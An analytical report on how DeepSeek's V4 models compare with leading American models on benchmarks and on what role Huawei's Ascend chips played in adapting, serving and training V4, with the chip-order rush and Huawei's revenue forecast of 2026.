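In a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for coding, 52% considered it ready to be their main coding model and another 39% leaned that way. Respondents complained of trivial mistakes, misread instructions and occasional overthinking. Their employer made the model, so the complaints are probably more informative than the approval.

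### Finding information in a million tokens

MRCR, a test from OpenAI, hides several nearly identical requests in a very long conversation. For example, the user might ask for several poems on the same subject, and at the end the model has to reproduce the second one. The score measures how closely its reply matches the correct text. The test is hard for V4 because merging tokens could blur similar passages.

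V4-Pro scored 83.5 at one million tokens, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro but more than nine points behind Opus 4.6. Its retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens but visibly weaker beyond that.

CorpusQA tests models on questions about a large collection of documents, and DeepSeek considers it closer to real use. The order was the same, with V4-Pro between Opus 4.6 and Gemini. V4-Pro answered only 62% of the questions correctly, so a user could not rely on it for this kind of work without checking its answers.

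DeepSeek itself ran both tests on Opus and Gemini so that all three models had the same settings. It left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's service failed to answer many requests. V4-Pro came second of the three, and how it compares with GPT-5.4 is unknown. Without reasoning, V4-Pro's MRCR score also fell, to 44.7.

### DeepSeek's estimate of the lag

V4's results outside coding were also mixed. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, V4-Pro answered 57.9% correctly, compared with 46.2% for Opus 4.6 and 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A system built around V4 scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, with proofs that software checked line by line. In blind comparisons on 30 Chinese office tasks, human judges rated V4-Pro at least as good as Opus 4.6 in 63% of cases.

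DeepSeek concluded that V4-Pro's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and trailed the frontier by about three to six months. It also rated V4-Pro slightly below the leading closed models as an agent. A developer has little reason to exaggerate its own lag, so the true gap is probably at least this large. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* accepts that V4 matched models about half a year old but finds no evidence in V4 that Chinese companies were closing the gap.

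### CAISI's evaluation

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a longer lag of about eight months. It tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks used private tasks, which were unlikely to have been in a model's training data. The table shows results for six of the nine, as percentages.

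| Test | Task | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software problems | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security challenges | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
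| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rated the models' overall ability on a scale where 200 more points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4-Pro's score was similar to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. V4-Pro was still the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

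The two estimates differ mostly because they use different tests. CAISI weighted each domain equally, so cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, which do not appear among DeepSeek's main results, made up two fifths of the total. V4-Pro was weak in both, but it did better than Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests.

CAISI and DeepSeek both ran SWE-bench Verified, so their results can be compared directly. Opus 4.6 scored about two points lower in CAISI's evaluation than in DeepSeek's table, and V4-Pro scored nearly seven points lower. CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of its instructions, software and token limits, but V4-Pro's drop was larger than Opus's, so part of their near-tie in DeepSeek's table may have depended on DeepSeek's own set-up.

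V4-Pro may have scored 44% on PortBench because the test is harder and better at separating strong models from weaker ones. GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as V4-Pro on both software tests, which makes it less likely that V4-Pro had seen the public tests in training.

CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead of China in AI, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and checked its installation of V4-Pro by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also found V4-Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests where it compared costs. CAISI ran the model on Nvidia chips, so its results don't measure the performance of Huawei's hardware.

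### Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into one index. V4-Pro scored 52 on it, up from 42 for V3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). By the end of April, GPT-5.5 led with 60, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with 57 each. Two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, had 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic thus already had stronger models than the ones DeepSeek compared V4 with.

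V4-Pro led all open-weight models on a test of office work within the index. But when it did not know the answer to a factual question, it gave a wrong one 94% of the time instead of declining. It generated 190 million tokens to complete the index, among the most of any model Artificial Analysis had tested. Even so, the run cost $1,071, less than a quarter of the $4,811 for Opus 4.7.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4-Pro is close to that average, while DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months would make V4's gap one of the smallest so far.

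### V4 and V4.1-Flash against the leading models of late 2026

DeepSeek improved V4 several times after April, but its competitors also improved their models, and Artificial Analysis replaced many of the tests in its index with harder ones. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model designs, points out that scores from different versions of the index can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Only scores in the same row of the table below are comparable.

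| Index version | DeepSeek model | Score | American model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | V4-Pro | 52 | GPT-5.5 | 60 |
| 4.1 | V4-Pro | 44 | GPT-5.5 | 55 |
| 4.1 | V4-Flash, July update | 50 | GPT-5.5 | 55 |
| 4.3 | V4.1-Flash | 40 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 |
| 5.0.1 | V4-Pro, August update | 23 | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave agent tasks more weight in the index. V4-Pro dropped to 44 and GPT-5.5 to 55, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, widening the gap from eight points to 11. This fits DeepSeek's own results, in which V4 was weaker at agentic work than at contests.

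Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the July update of V4-Flash, which kept the April version's design and size, scored ten points higher than that version and six points higher than the much larger V4-Pro. It still scored five points below GPT-5.5, which had been available since April, so on this index DeepSeek's best model at the end of July was more than three months behind the frontier.

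The August update of V4-Pro ranked third among open-weight models and about ten points behind the best closed ones, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Surge AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI developers, measured a similar improvement. The released V4-Pro scored 59.7 on Surge's Tuesday Work Index, up 10.6 points from the preview, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 66.8. V4-Pro's size no longer gave it much of an advantage. In mid-August, a Qwen model with only 27 billion parameters came within one point of it on Artificial Analysis' index, a result noted by the software developer Simon Willison, who called the small model "truly astonishing" (Willison, 2026).

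DeepSeek presented V4.1-Flash in September as equal to the closed frontier models on standard agent tests, including Terminal-Bench 2.1. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* concedes a gap in work with images and on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, such as those in the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model completed 27% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*. It did well on reasoning over long documents, scoring 84%, and its overall score of 40 was one point above Grok 4.5, an American model from July. The strongest models scored well above both, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on the same version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*.

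Version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in the autumn, is harder still. It gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. At least half of the coding score comes from making changes to open-source projects, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析* lists the August V4-Pro's score as 23, the median for comparable open-weight models.

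OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57, apparently on the same version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. V4-Pro accepts only text, which puts it at a disadvantage on the few tests that include images. One of these, on long PDF documents, counts for just 5% of the index, so images cannot explain most of the 34-point gap. In November OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second overall.

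## What V4 ran on Huawei chips at launch

The jobs Huawei's chips did for V4 are better evidence about the hardware than V4's benchmark scores, which would be much the same on any chip that ran the model correctly. Press reports in April 2026 often merged four claims about those jobs: that engineers had adapted V4 to Ascend chips, and that DeepSeek had used the chips to serve V4 to users, to post-train it, and to pre-train it. Adapting a model takes engineers and a few test machines, while serving it takes a large stock of reliable chips. Pre-training is the hardest of the four, and DeepSeek had already failed to train R2 on Ascend.

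| Claim | Public statements by the end of April 2026 | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to Ascend | DeepSeek and Huawei both confirmed this for inference | How speed compared with Nvidia chips |
| Served to users on Ascend | DeepSeek expected Ascend 950 supernodes to ease its shortage later in 2026 | How much of its traffic already ran on Ascend |
| Post-trained on Ascend | Huawei said its chips did part of V4-Flash's training | Which stage, and how much of it |
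| Pre-trained on Ascend | Only the same statement from Huawei | Which chips did the rest of the work |

### Adapting V4 and serving it

DeepSeek said at launch that it had finished adapting V4 for inference on Ascend, according to EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). Hours later, Huawei engineers said in a livestream that the whole supernode line was "fully adapted" to V4 for inference and that both new chips, the 950PR and the 950DT, had supported the model from the first day, according to Chow and Chen in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*.

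V4 also ran on other companies' chips at launch. DeepSeek had given Chinese companies such as Huawei early access to the model in February but had not shared it with American chipmakers, according to Baptista's Reuters report on the launch. Even so, NVIDIA had instructions for serving V4 on its own chips ready on release day. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, also got V4-Flash running that day on more than eight chip architectures, including those of the Chinese companies Hygon and Moore Threads.

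Huawei's early support was still an achievement. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software handled V4 well on the first day. AMD's MI355X produced one or two tokens per second for each user, too slow to be usable. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software worked from the start.

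The same study examined timing records of V4-Flash running on the 950DT, but left a direct speed comparison between Huawei and Nvidia chips for a later article. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that DeepSeek's models could perform similarly on both companies' hardware, but Reuters gave no measurements to support this.

There is less evidence about serving. Shan and colleagues said in June that Huawei chips had served part of DeepSeek's official API, the service that developers pay to use, since release day, but they didn't say how much. The new 950PR chips can't have contributed much at first, since Reuters reported that mass production began only in April, with full-scale shipments to follow in the second half of the year. Older chips may have helped. Cunningham (2026) says in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that DeepSeek had run earlier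 models on the 910C by converting their numbers to eight-bit integers, and vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* describes an eight-bit version of V4-Flash for older Ascend servers.

Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 through their cloud services on release day. Reuters wrote that Tencent deployed it on "domestic nodes", but the phrase refers to data centres in China and does not identify the chips in them.

### What Huawei's training claim covered

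Huawei said on release day that V4-Flash was partly trained on its chips, but Cunningham points out that Huawei did not specify which stage of training. Baptista reports that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips but did not say whether it had also used them to train V4. Quartz (2026) reported that the split between Huawei and Nvidia hardware was unknown.

Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek itself said it had used Ascend chips to train V4. The text of DeepSeek's English launch notice mentions neither Huawei nor any training hardware, so Fortune may have attributed Huawei's statement to DeepSeek.

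In a Chinese stockbroker's report, *国产化训练从 0 到 1 里程碑，战略意义大于性能意义*, Wang (2026) calls V4 a "zero to one" milestone for training on Chinese hardware. Wang writes that Ascend chips were used in training V4-Flash and that work to adapt V4-Pro's training was still under way. Wang nevertheless concludes that V4 proved Chinese chips could support the training of a top general-purpose model, but partial use on the smaller model doesn't show that. The report also recommends shares in Chinese chip companies.

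Ascend chips more likely contributed to post-training. DeepSeek first made specialist versions of V4 for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work. Each specialist learned from good examples and then from reinforcement learning, in which it wrote many answers and the training software reinforced the better ones. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists, using text that the single model had generated. Much of this work is inference, which independent copies of a model can do on separate machines, as Cunningham notes. Huawei's statement would be true even if its chips had only generated practice answers for V4-Flash.

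Huawei also had reference code for fine-tuning V4 on its A3 supernode, according to Zhang (2026) in *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. The code is evidence that Huawei's customers could try this, but not that DeepSeek had done it. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the Shenzhen government said in June that a team had post-trained V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. That work was separate from DeepSeek's own training.

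The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, contains indirect evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 at least partly on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek built the training software on the framework it had used for V3. To make the results of the backward pass exactly repeatable, it gave each "streaming multiprocessor" its own storage area for partial sums. The backward pass calculates how each weight should change and happens only in training. "Streaming multiprocessor" is Nvidia's name for the basic computing unit of its chips, and Ascend chips are built differently. DeepSeek evidently wrote at least some of its training code for Nvidia hardware, though this does not rule out some training on Ascend.

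The size of the two models also limits how much Huawei's claim can cover. A common estimate of the arithmetic in pre-training is six operations per active parameter per token:

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

V4-Flash accounts for about a fifth of the total. Huawei claimed only part of V4-Flash's training, but even if Ascend chips had done all of its pre-training, other chips would still have done about four fifths of the work.

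### Scarce capacity and the price of V4-Pro

DeepSeek said at launch that V4-Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", which also limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle. DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Ascend 950 supernodes were available in large numbers in the second half of 2026. This suggests the new chips provided little of V4-Pro's capacity in April.

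The most expensive V4-Pro tokens cost 24 yuan (about $3.30) per million, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*. That is 12 times the 2 yuan Wang gives as V4-Flash's output price. V4-Pro has only 3.8 times as many active parameters as V4-Flash and 5.6 times as many in total, so the price difference was much larger than the difference in computation or memory, which fits DeepSeek's explanation. But DeepSeek discounted V4-Pro by 75% for developers within days and made the cut permanent in May, before the supernodes had arrived in large numbers, so the launch price was not a reliable measure of the shortage.

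### The Ascend 950PR compared with Nvidia's H20 and H200

These are the manufacturers' own figures for each chip. Huawei announced its figures in September 2025, before the 950PR was in production.

| | Ascend 950PR | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit operations per second | 1,000 trillion | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| Four-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | no four-bit units | no four-bit units |
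| Memory | 128 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth to other chips | 2 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

Reuters reported, without giving figures, that the 950PR significantly outperformed the H20 but trailed the H200. The specifications support this for arithmetic, where the 950PR is more than three times as fast as the H20 in eight-bit calculations and about half as fast as the H200. But the H20 reads its memory two and a half times as fast as the 950PR, so it could still be faster at decode, the stage in which a model writes its answer. The H200 also reads its memory faster than the 950PR.

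A single V4-Pro expert has about 66 million weights, which take up 33 MB at four bits each. The 950PR needs roughly 21 microseconds to read those weights from memory, but only 0.13 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it therefore has to process about 160 tokens with the same expert at once, compared with fewer than 20 for an H20. Prefill easily supplies that many tokens because it reads the whole prompt at once, but decode does so only when the server is handling many users together.

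Reuters reported that the 950PR was the only Chinese chip to support a more compressed number format. This is probably the four-bit format, since Wang writes that the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon already offered eight-bit arithmetic. V4 gains less from the format than one would expect from the table, because the indexer can use the higher four-bit speed but the experts can't, since their inputs are eight-bit.

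The 950PR has more memory than Nvidia's H100, which has 80 GB, and less than the H200. Its eight-bit speed is half that of either Nvidia chip, since both use the same processor. TrendForce relayed a Chinese research firm's view that the 950PR ranks between the two, which is true of memory capacity but not of eight-bit speed.

Not every 950PR matches Huawei's announced figures. According to Shan and Patel (2026) in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, only some of the processors and memory stacks manufactured reach the target, so Huawei sells the weaker ones as separate variants. The chip they tested had the full 128 GB of memory (strictly 128 GiB). Cunningham gives a range of 112 to 144 GB for the 950 series. *How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China’s AI Chip Landscape*, by Architects' Tech Alliance, gives a four-bit speed of 1,560 trillion operations per second, about a fifth below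 Huawei's announced figure. It also says the chip has up to 2.87 times the performance of an H20.

### Hiding data transfer behind computation

DeepSeek says in the technical report that it validated one component of V4, which handles the traffic between experts, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. V4-Pro's experts do not fit on one chip, so the software spreads them over many. In each layer, every token needs six experts, which may be on six different chips.

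The work has four steps. In dispatch, the chips send each token's data to the chips that hold its experts. Each expert then does two rounds of matrix multiplication, which DeepSeek calls Linear-1 and Linear-2. In combine, the chips send the results back. Link speed limits dispatch and combine, while arithmetic speed limits the matrix multiplications. If a chip finishes each step before it starts the next, its arithmetic units are idle during the transfers.

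Earlier methods overlapped dispatch with Linear-1 and combine with Linear-2, but all the experts had to finish Linear-1 before any could begin Linear-2. DeepSeek divides the experts on each chip into small groups called waves, and each wave can start as soon as its own data arrives. While the chip computes one wave, it receives the data for the next and sends out the results of finished experts.

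With V4-Flash's dimensions, the method should in theory make this part of the model 1.92 times faster, which implies that without overlap the chip would spend almost half its time waiting for data. Compared with well-optimised code that runs the steps separately, DeepSeek measured speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times for general inference and up to 1.96 times for tasks where quick responses matter, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning.

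DeepSeek did not give separate results for Nvidia and Ascend, so the figures do not show how fast either chip is. It measured the speedups on inference, including the answer-generating part of reinforcement learning, and not on pre-training. But Wang cites them as proof that the method solved the communication bottleneck on Chinese hardware and made it possible to train trillion-parameter models there.

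DeepSeek also worked out how fast the links between chips need to be. Let *h* be the length of the list of numbers that represents a token (7,168 in V4-Pro) and *d* the inner width of an expert (3,072). For each token, an expert multiplies by three matrices of *h* × *d* weights. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, which makes 6*hd* operations, or about 132 million. Dispatch sends *h* numbers of one byte each, and combine returns *h* numbers of two bytes each, for a total of 3*h* bytes, or about 21,500. The ratio is

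6*hd* / 3*h* = 2*d* = 6,144 FLOPs per byte

The transfer stays hidden if it takes no longer than the computation. A chip that does *C* operations per second therefore needs a link bandwidth of at least *C* / 6,144 bytes per second. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is about 163 GB per second.

This is also the requirement for the 950PR, whose eight-bit speed is 10¹⁵ operations per second. Its links run at 2 TB per second, about 12 times the requirement, or about six times in each direction if that figure combines traffic both ways. The H200 needs 322 GB per second because its arithmetic is faster, and its links are also fast enough. Faster links are the 950PR's clearest hardware advantage over the H200, but they therefore make little difference to this part of V4. DeepSeek advises chipmakers not to spend chip area on bandwidth beyond the threshold.

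The calculation uses peak speeds and leaves out the delay before each transfer, which matters more for small transfers. DeepSeek had each chip fetch data from the others because notifying a chip of every small delivery took too long. It also found that running a chip's arithmetic, memory and links at full load at the same time could exceed its power limit and force it to slow down.

DeepSeek published this component's code in April as MegaMoE, but only for CUDA. Huawei's own set-up for V4 used different dispatch and combine routines, which also merge communication with calculation.

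### Moving V4 from CUDA to CANN

Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, and much of that code can stay the same on another chip. Kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, are the difficult part. CANN already had kernels for standard operations, but engineers had to write new ones for the many operations that V4 introduced. MindStudio's *特性设计:TensorCast 适配 DeepSeek-V4 模型(Flash/Pro)* (2026), a design note for Huawei's developer tools, lists features of V4 that the tools' existing code for V3.2 could not handle. These include the hyper-connections between layers and the different rates at which layers merge tokens in the cache.

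Programmers can't translate a CUDA kernel line by line for Ascend chips, because these chips have separate cores for matrix multiplication and for simpler operations on lists of numbers, and each kind runs its own code. Programmers have to split an operation such as attention between the two kinds and time the handovers so that neither sits idle. For V4, Huawei also moved some of the planning, such as deciding which core reads which part of the cache, to small general-purpose processors on the Ascend chip. This avoids a slow exchange with the server's main processor at every step.

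Once the kernels give correct results, engineers still have to make them fast. Huawei ran independent operations in parallel so that, for instance, merging tokens for the cache could take place entirely during other work. AMD's engineers made V4-Pro more than 100 times faster on the MI355X in 26 days of such tuning, mostly by replacing generic code with specialised kernels. Huawei had early access to the model, so it did much of this work before the release.

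Huawei also tried to reduce its customers' work. Companies that tested the 950PR liked that it responded faster and was more compatible with CUDA than earlier Ascend chips, according to a Reuters report that Wccftech quotes.

DeepSeek wrote most of V4's specialised kernels in TileLang, a programming language from a team at Peking University. The programmer describes a calculation in terms of blocks of data, and a compiler works out the chip's detailed instructions. The compiler uses a mathematical solver to check the positions of data in memory, which lets it apply more aggressive optimisations safely. DeepSeek also cut the time the main processor spends on checks before each kernel starts, from tens or hundreds of microseconds to less than one.

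TileLang needs a separate version of its compiler for each type of chip, and the fastest kernels still need adjustments for particular hardware. Wang therefore overstates what TileLang can do in arguing that it freed V4 completely from CUDA because the same code could run on Nvidia and Ascend chips without rewriting its core. DeepSeek presents TileLang mainly as a way to write fast kernels quickly, and it checked the results against hand-written CUDA code. According to Shan and Patel, DeepSeek did not release Ascend support for TileLang and its main kernel libraries until 30 September. It published its production inference code for Ascend only in December (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). In April, outside developers who wanted to run V4 on Ascend had to rely mainly on Huawei's code.

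## The rush for chips and the $12 billion forecast, April and May 2026

Chinese internet companies ordered Huawei's 950PR in bulk before DeepSeek published V4 or any of its results. The first large purchase plan dates from December 2025, although news coverage in late April and May often presented the orders as a reaction to the release.

### Order reports from December 2025 to 1 May 2026

In December 2025, ByteDance reportedly planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. TechNode (2025), relaying a Chinese trade site, said ByteDance wanted the chips because the loss of Nvidia's H20 had left it short of computing capacity, and because its cloud business and its AI application Doubao were processing rapidly growing numbers of tokens.

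Huawei sent customers samples of the 950PR in January. The tests went well, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to place orders, according to Reuters' *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026), published on 27 March. Huawei had previously struggled to sell large numbers of the older 910C to big private technology companies. Two of Reuters' sources said Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of the 950PR chips in 2026. The article does not mention V4.

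The chip orders were first linked to V4 in early April, more than two weeks before its release. The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had already placed bulk orders for hundreds of thousands of the chips to prepare for V4, which they wanted to sell through their cloud services and build into their own applications. The orders had raised the price of the 950PR by 20% in the preceding weeks. This is the best-sourced of the order reports because it draws on five people with direct knowledge of the purchases, but it does not break the orders down by company.

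On 29 April, five days after the release, Reuters reported that the same three companies were approaching Huawei about new orders, citing three people who knew about the talks. Two of the sources said cloud companies and firms that rent out AI chips were also rushing to buy. This is evidence of interest, but the talks may not lead to purchases, and the sources gave no quantities.

On 1 May, the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* reported an internal Huawei forecast of about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, citing two anonymous sources. Huawei based the forecast on orders it had already received, mostly for the 950PR, but still had to make and deliver the chips before the orders became revenue. The sources said the figure could rise if production grew faster than planned. *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at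 least 60% this year* (Arámburo, 2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

The Financial Times also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had disclosed this.

All these reports rely on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people. The Financial Times dates the start of the 950PR's mass production to March, while Reuters and The Information date it to April. The Financial Times' sources may have been counting from 21 March, when Huawei launched the Atlas 350, a card built around the chip, according to TrendForce. Either way, Huawei had committed to volume production before V4 came out.

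### Why a cloud company needs chips that run V4 well

Because V4's weights are open, any cloud company can sell access to the model. Alibaba's cloud service charged the same prices as DeepSeek. When companies sell the same model at the same price, their profit depends largely on the cost of generating each token, which in turn depends on how many tokens they get from each chip.

Suppose a group of chips costs 300 yuan an hour to own and run, and generates 10,000 tokens per second. That is 36 million tokens an hour, at a cost of 8.3 yuan per million. If better software doubles the speed, the cost falls to 4.2 yuan per million. DeepSeek's discounted price for V4-Pro's output was 6 yuan per million tokens, so on output alone the company would lose money at the first speed and make money at the second. The costs and speeds here are invented, but the same calculation applies to any chip.

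A cloud company also needs enough chips for its busiest hours. Otherwise it has to slow its service down or turn requests away.

V4 also ran on Nvidia chips from the first day, so a company with idle H20s could have used those. V4 created demand for Huawei's 950PR in particular because Chinese companies could not buy enough Nvidia chips. If they could have, much of the extra demand would probably have gone to Nvidia.

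V4 also needs fewer chips than V3.2 to serve the same long requests, so its release did not necessarily increase chip purchases. Demand for chips grows only if usage rises enough to outweigh that saving. Reuters reasoned that V4's availability on large cloud platforms would sharply increase the number of queries, which is plausible, but it gave no traffic figures.

### What the forecast implies about prices

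If all $12 billion came from the planned 750,000 950PRs, the average price would be

$12 billion / 750,000 = $16,000 per chip

This is more than twice the price that Reuters' sources gave in March. They said a 950PR card would cost about 50,000 yuan ($6,900) and a premium version with faster memory about 70,000 yuan ($9,700). The table shows what 750,000 chips would bring in at these prices, with and without the 20% increase reported in April.

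| Assumed price | Per chip | Revenue from 750,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version, March price | $6,900 | $5.2 billion |
| Standard version, 20% more | $8,300 | $6.2 billion |
| Premium version, March price | $9,700 | $7.2 billion |
| Premium version, 20% more | $11,600 | $8.7 billion |
| Price needed for the whole forecast | $16,000 | $12 billion |

Even if every customer bought the premium version at the higher price, Huawei would be more than $3 billion short of the $12 billion forecast. The rest would have to come from other products, which is consistent with the Financial Times' statement that most of the orders were for the 950PR. If "most" refers to value, the 950PR accounts for at least $6 billion, or $8,000 per chip, which is close to the standard version's price after the increase.

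The most obvious other product is the 910C, and Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of them in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Adding the 950PRs brings the total to 1.35 million chips, and the average price needed to reach $12 billion drops to about $8,900. Huawei's 2025 revenue of $7.5 billion, divided by the roughly 812,000 cards that IDC counted, is about $9,200 per card, so at these volumes Huawei could meet the forecast without raising its average price.

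But Huawei may not have been able to make that many of both. According to the same Bloomberg report, Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Dies are the pieces of silicon that go into a finished chip. (TrendForce says 1.6 million "units".) Each 910C contains two dies, so 600,000 of them would use 1.2 million and leave 400,000 for everything else. Huawei must have either raised its target by March or decided to make fewer 910Cs. If it made fewer, it would need a higher average price, or more revenue from the 950DT, which was due in the fourth quarter. Huawei may also count some of the equipment it sells with the chips, such as the networking in a supernode.

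Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese suppliers would sell about $21 billion of AI chips in China in 2026. Huawei's $12 billion forecast would be 57% of that, but still well below Nvidia's $17.1 billion of sales in China in its 2025 fiscal year, which came mostly from the H20.

### The H200 in spring 2026

Nvidia might have met much of this demand if it could have delivered the H200, and in March it seemed close to doing so. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had US licences and orders from Chinese customers, and had restarted production to fill those orders, according to the Financial Times and The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Reuters reported that month that the Chinese authorities had recently approved the chip too. Nvidia had reportedly asked Chinese buyers to pay in full in advance, which would protect it if Beijing made them cancel.

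By the end of April no H200s had arrived, because the US and Chinese governments had set incompatible conditions. US regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told technology companies to use Nvidia chips only in data centres abroad, so Chinese customs did not clear any H200s.

In April, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing that no Nvidia H200 chips had been sent to China. He said the Chinese government had not let companies buy them because it was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". On 5 May, Senator Chris Coons asked him for the exact numbers licensed and shipped, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026).

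On 14 May, while Huang was in Beijing with President Trump, the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah carried a Reuters report on the H200 sales. The Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. One source said the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of an unspecified change on the American side. Beijing also worried that someone could tamper with the chips while they passed through the United States, a detour that let Washington collect its 25%. Two new Chinese regulations on supply chain security had added to the pressure to avoid foreign technology.

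Ten companies could have bought 75,000 H200s each, or 750,000 in total, the same number as the 950PRs Huawei planned to ship. At the roughly $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers had agreed to pay earlier in the year, the H200s would have cost about $20 billion, far more than Huawei's $12 billion forecast. They would also have provided about twice as much eight-bit computing power as the 950PRs. Even a partial delivery could have taken a lot of business from Huawei.

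### How much of the demand V4 caused

Several publications named V4 as the main cause of the demand. Tom's Hardware wrote in May that the demand "can be largely attributed" to the model's release. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) called the rush a direct consequence of DeepSeek's decision to optimise V4 for Ascend. It also reported that shares in SMIC, which manufactures the chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong after the launch. The rise shows that investors expected more business for SMIC, but they had the same news reports as everyone else, so it doesn't independently confirm V4's role.

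The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue* went further and cited the Financial Times as saying that Huawei had received the orders after V4's release. The newspaper did not write this. It gave no dates for the orders and attributed them to Chinese companies' search for alternatives to Nvidia. The Deep Dive's version is also unlikely because the forecast came only a week after the release, and The Information had already reported orders for hundreds of thousands of chips.

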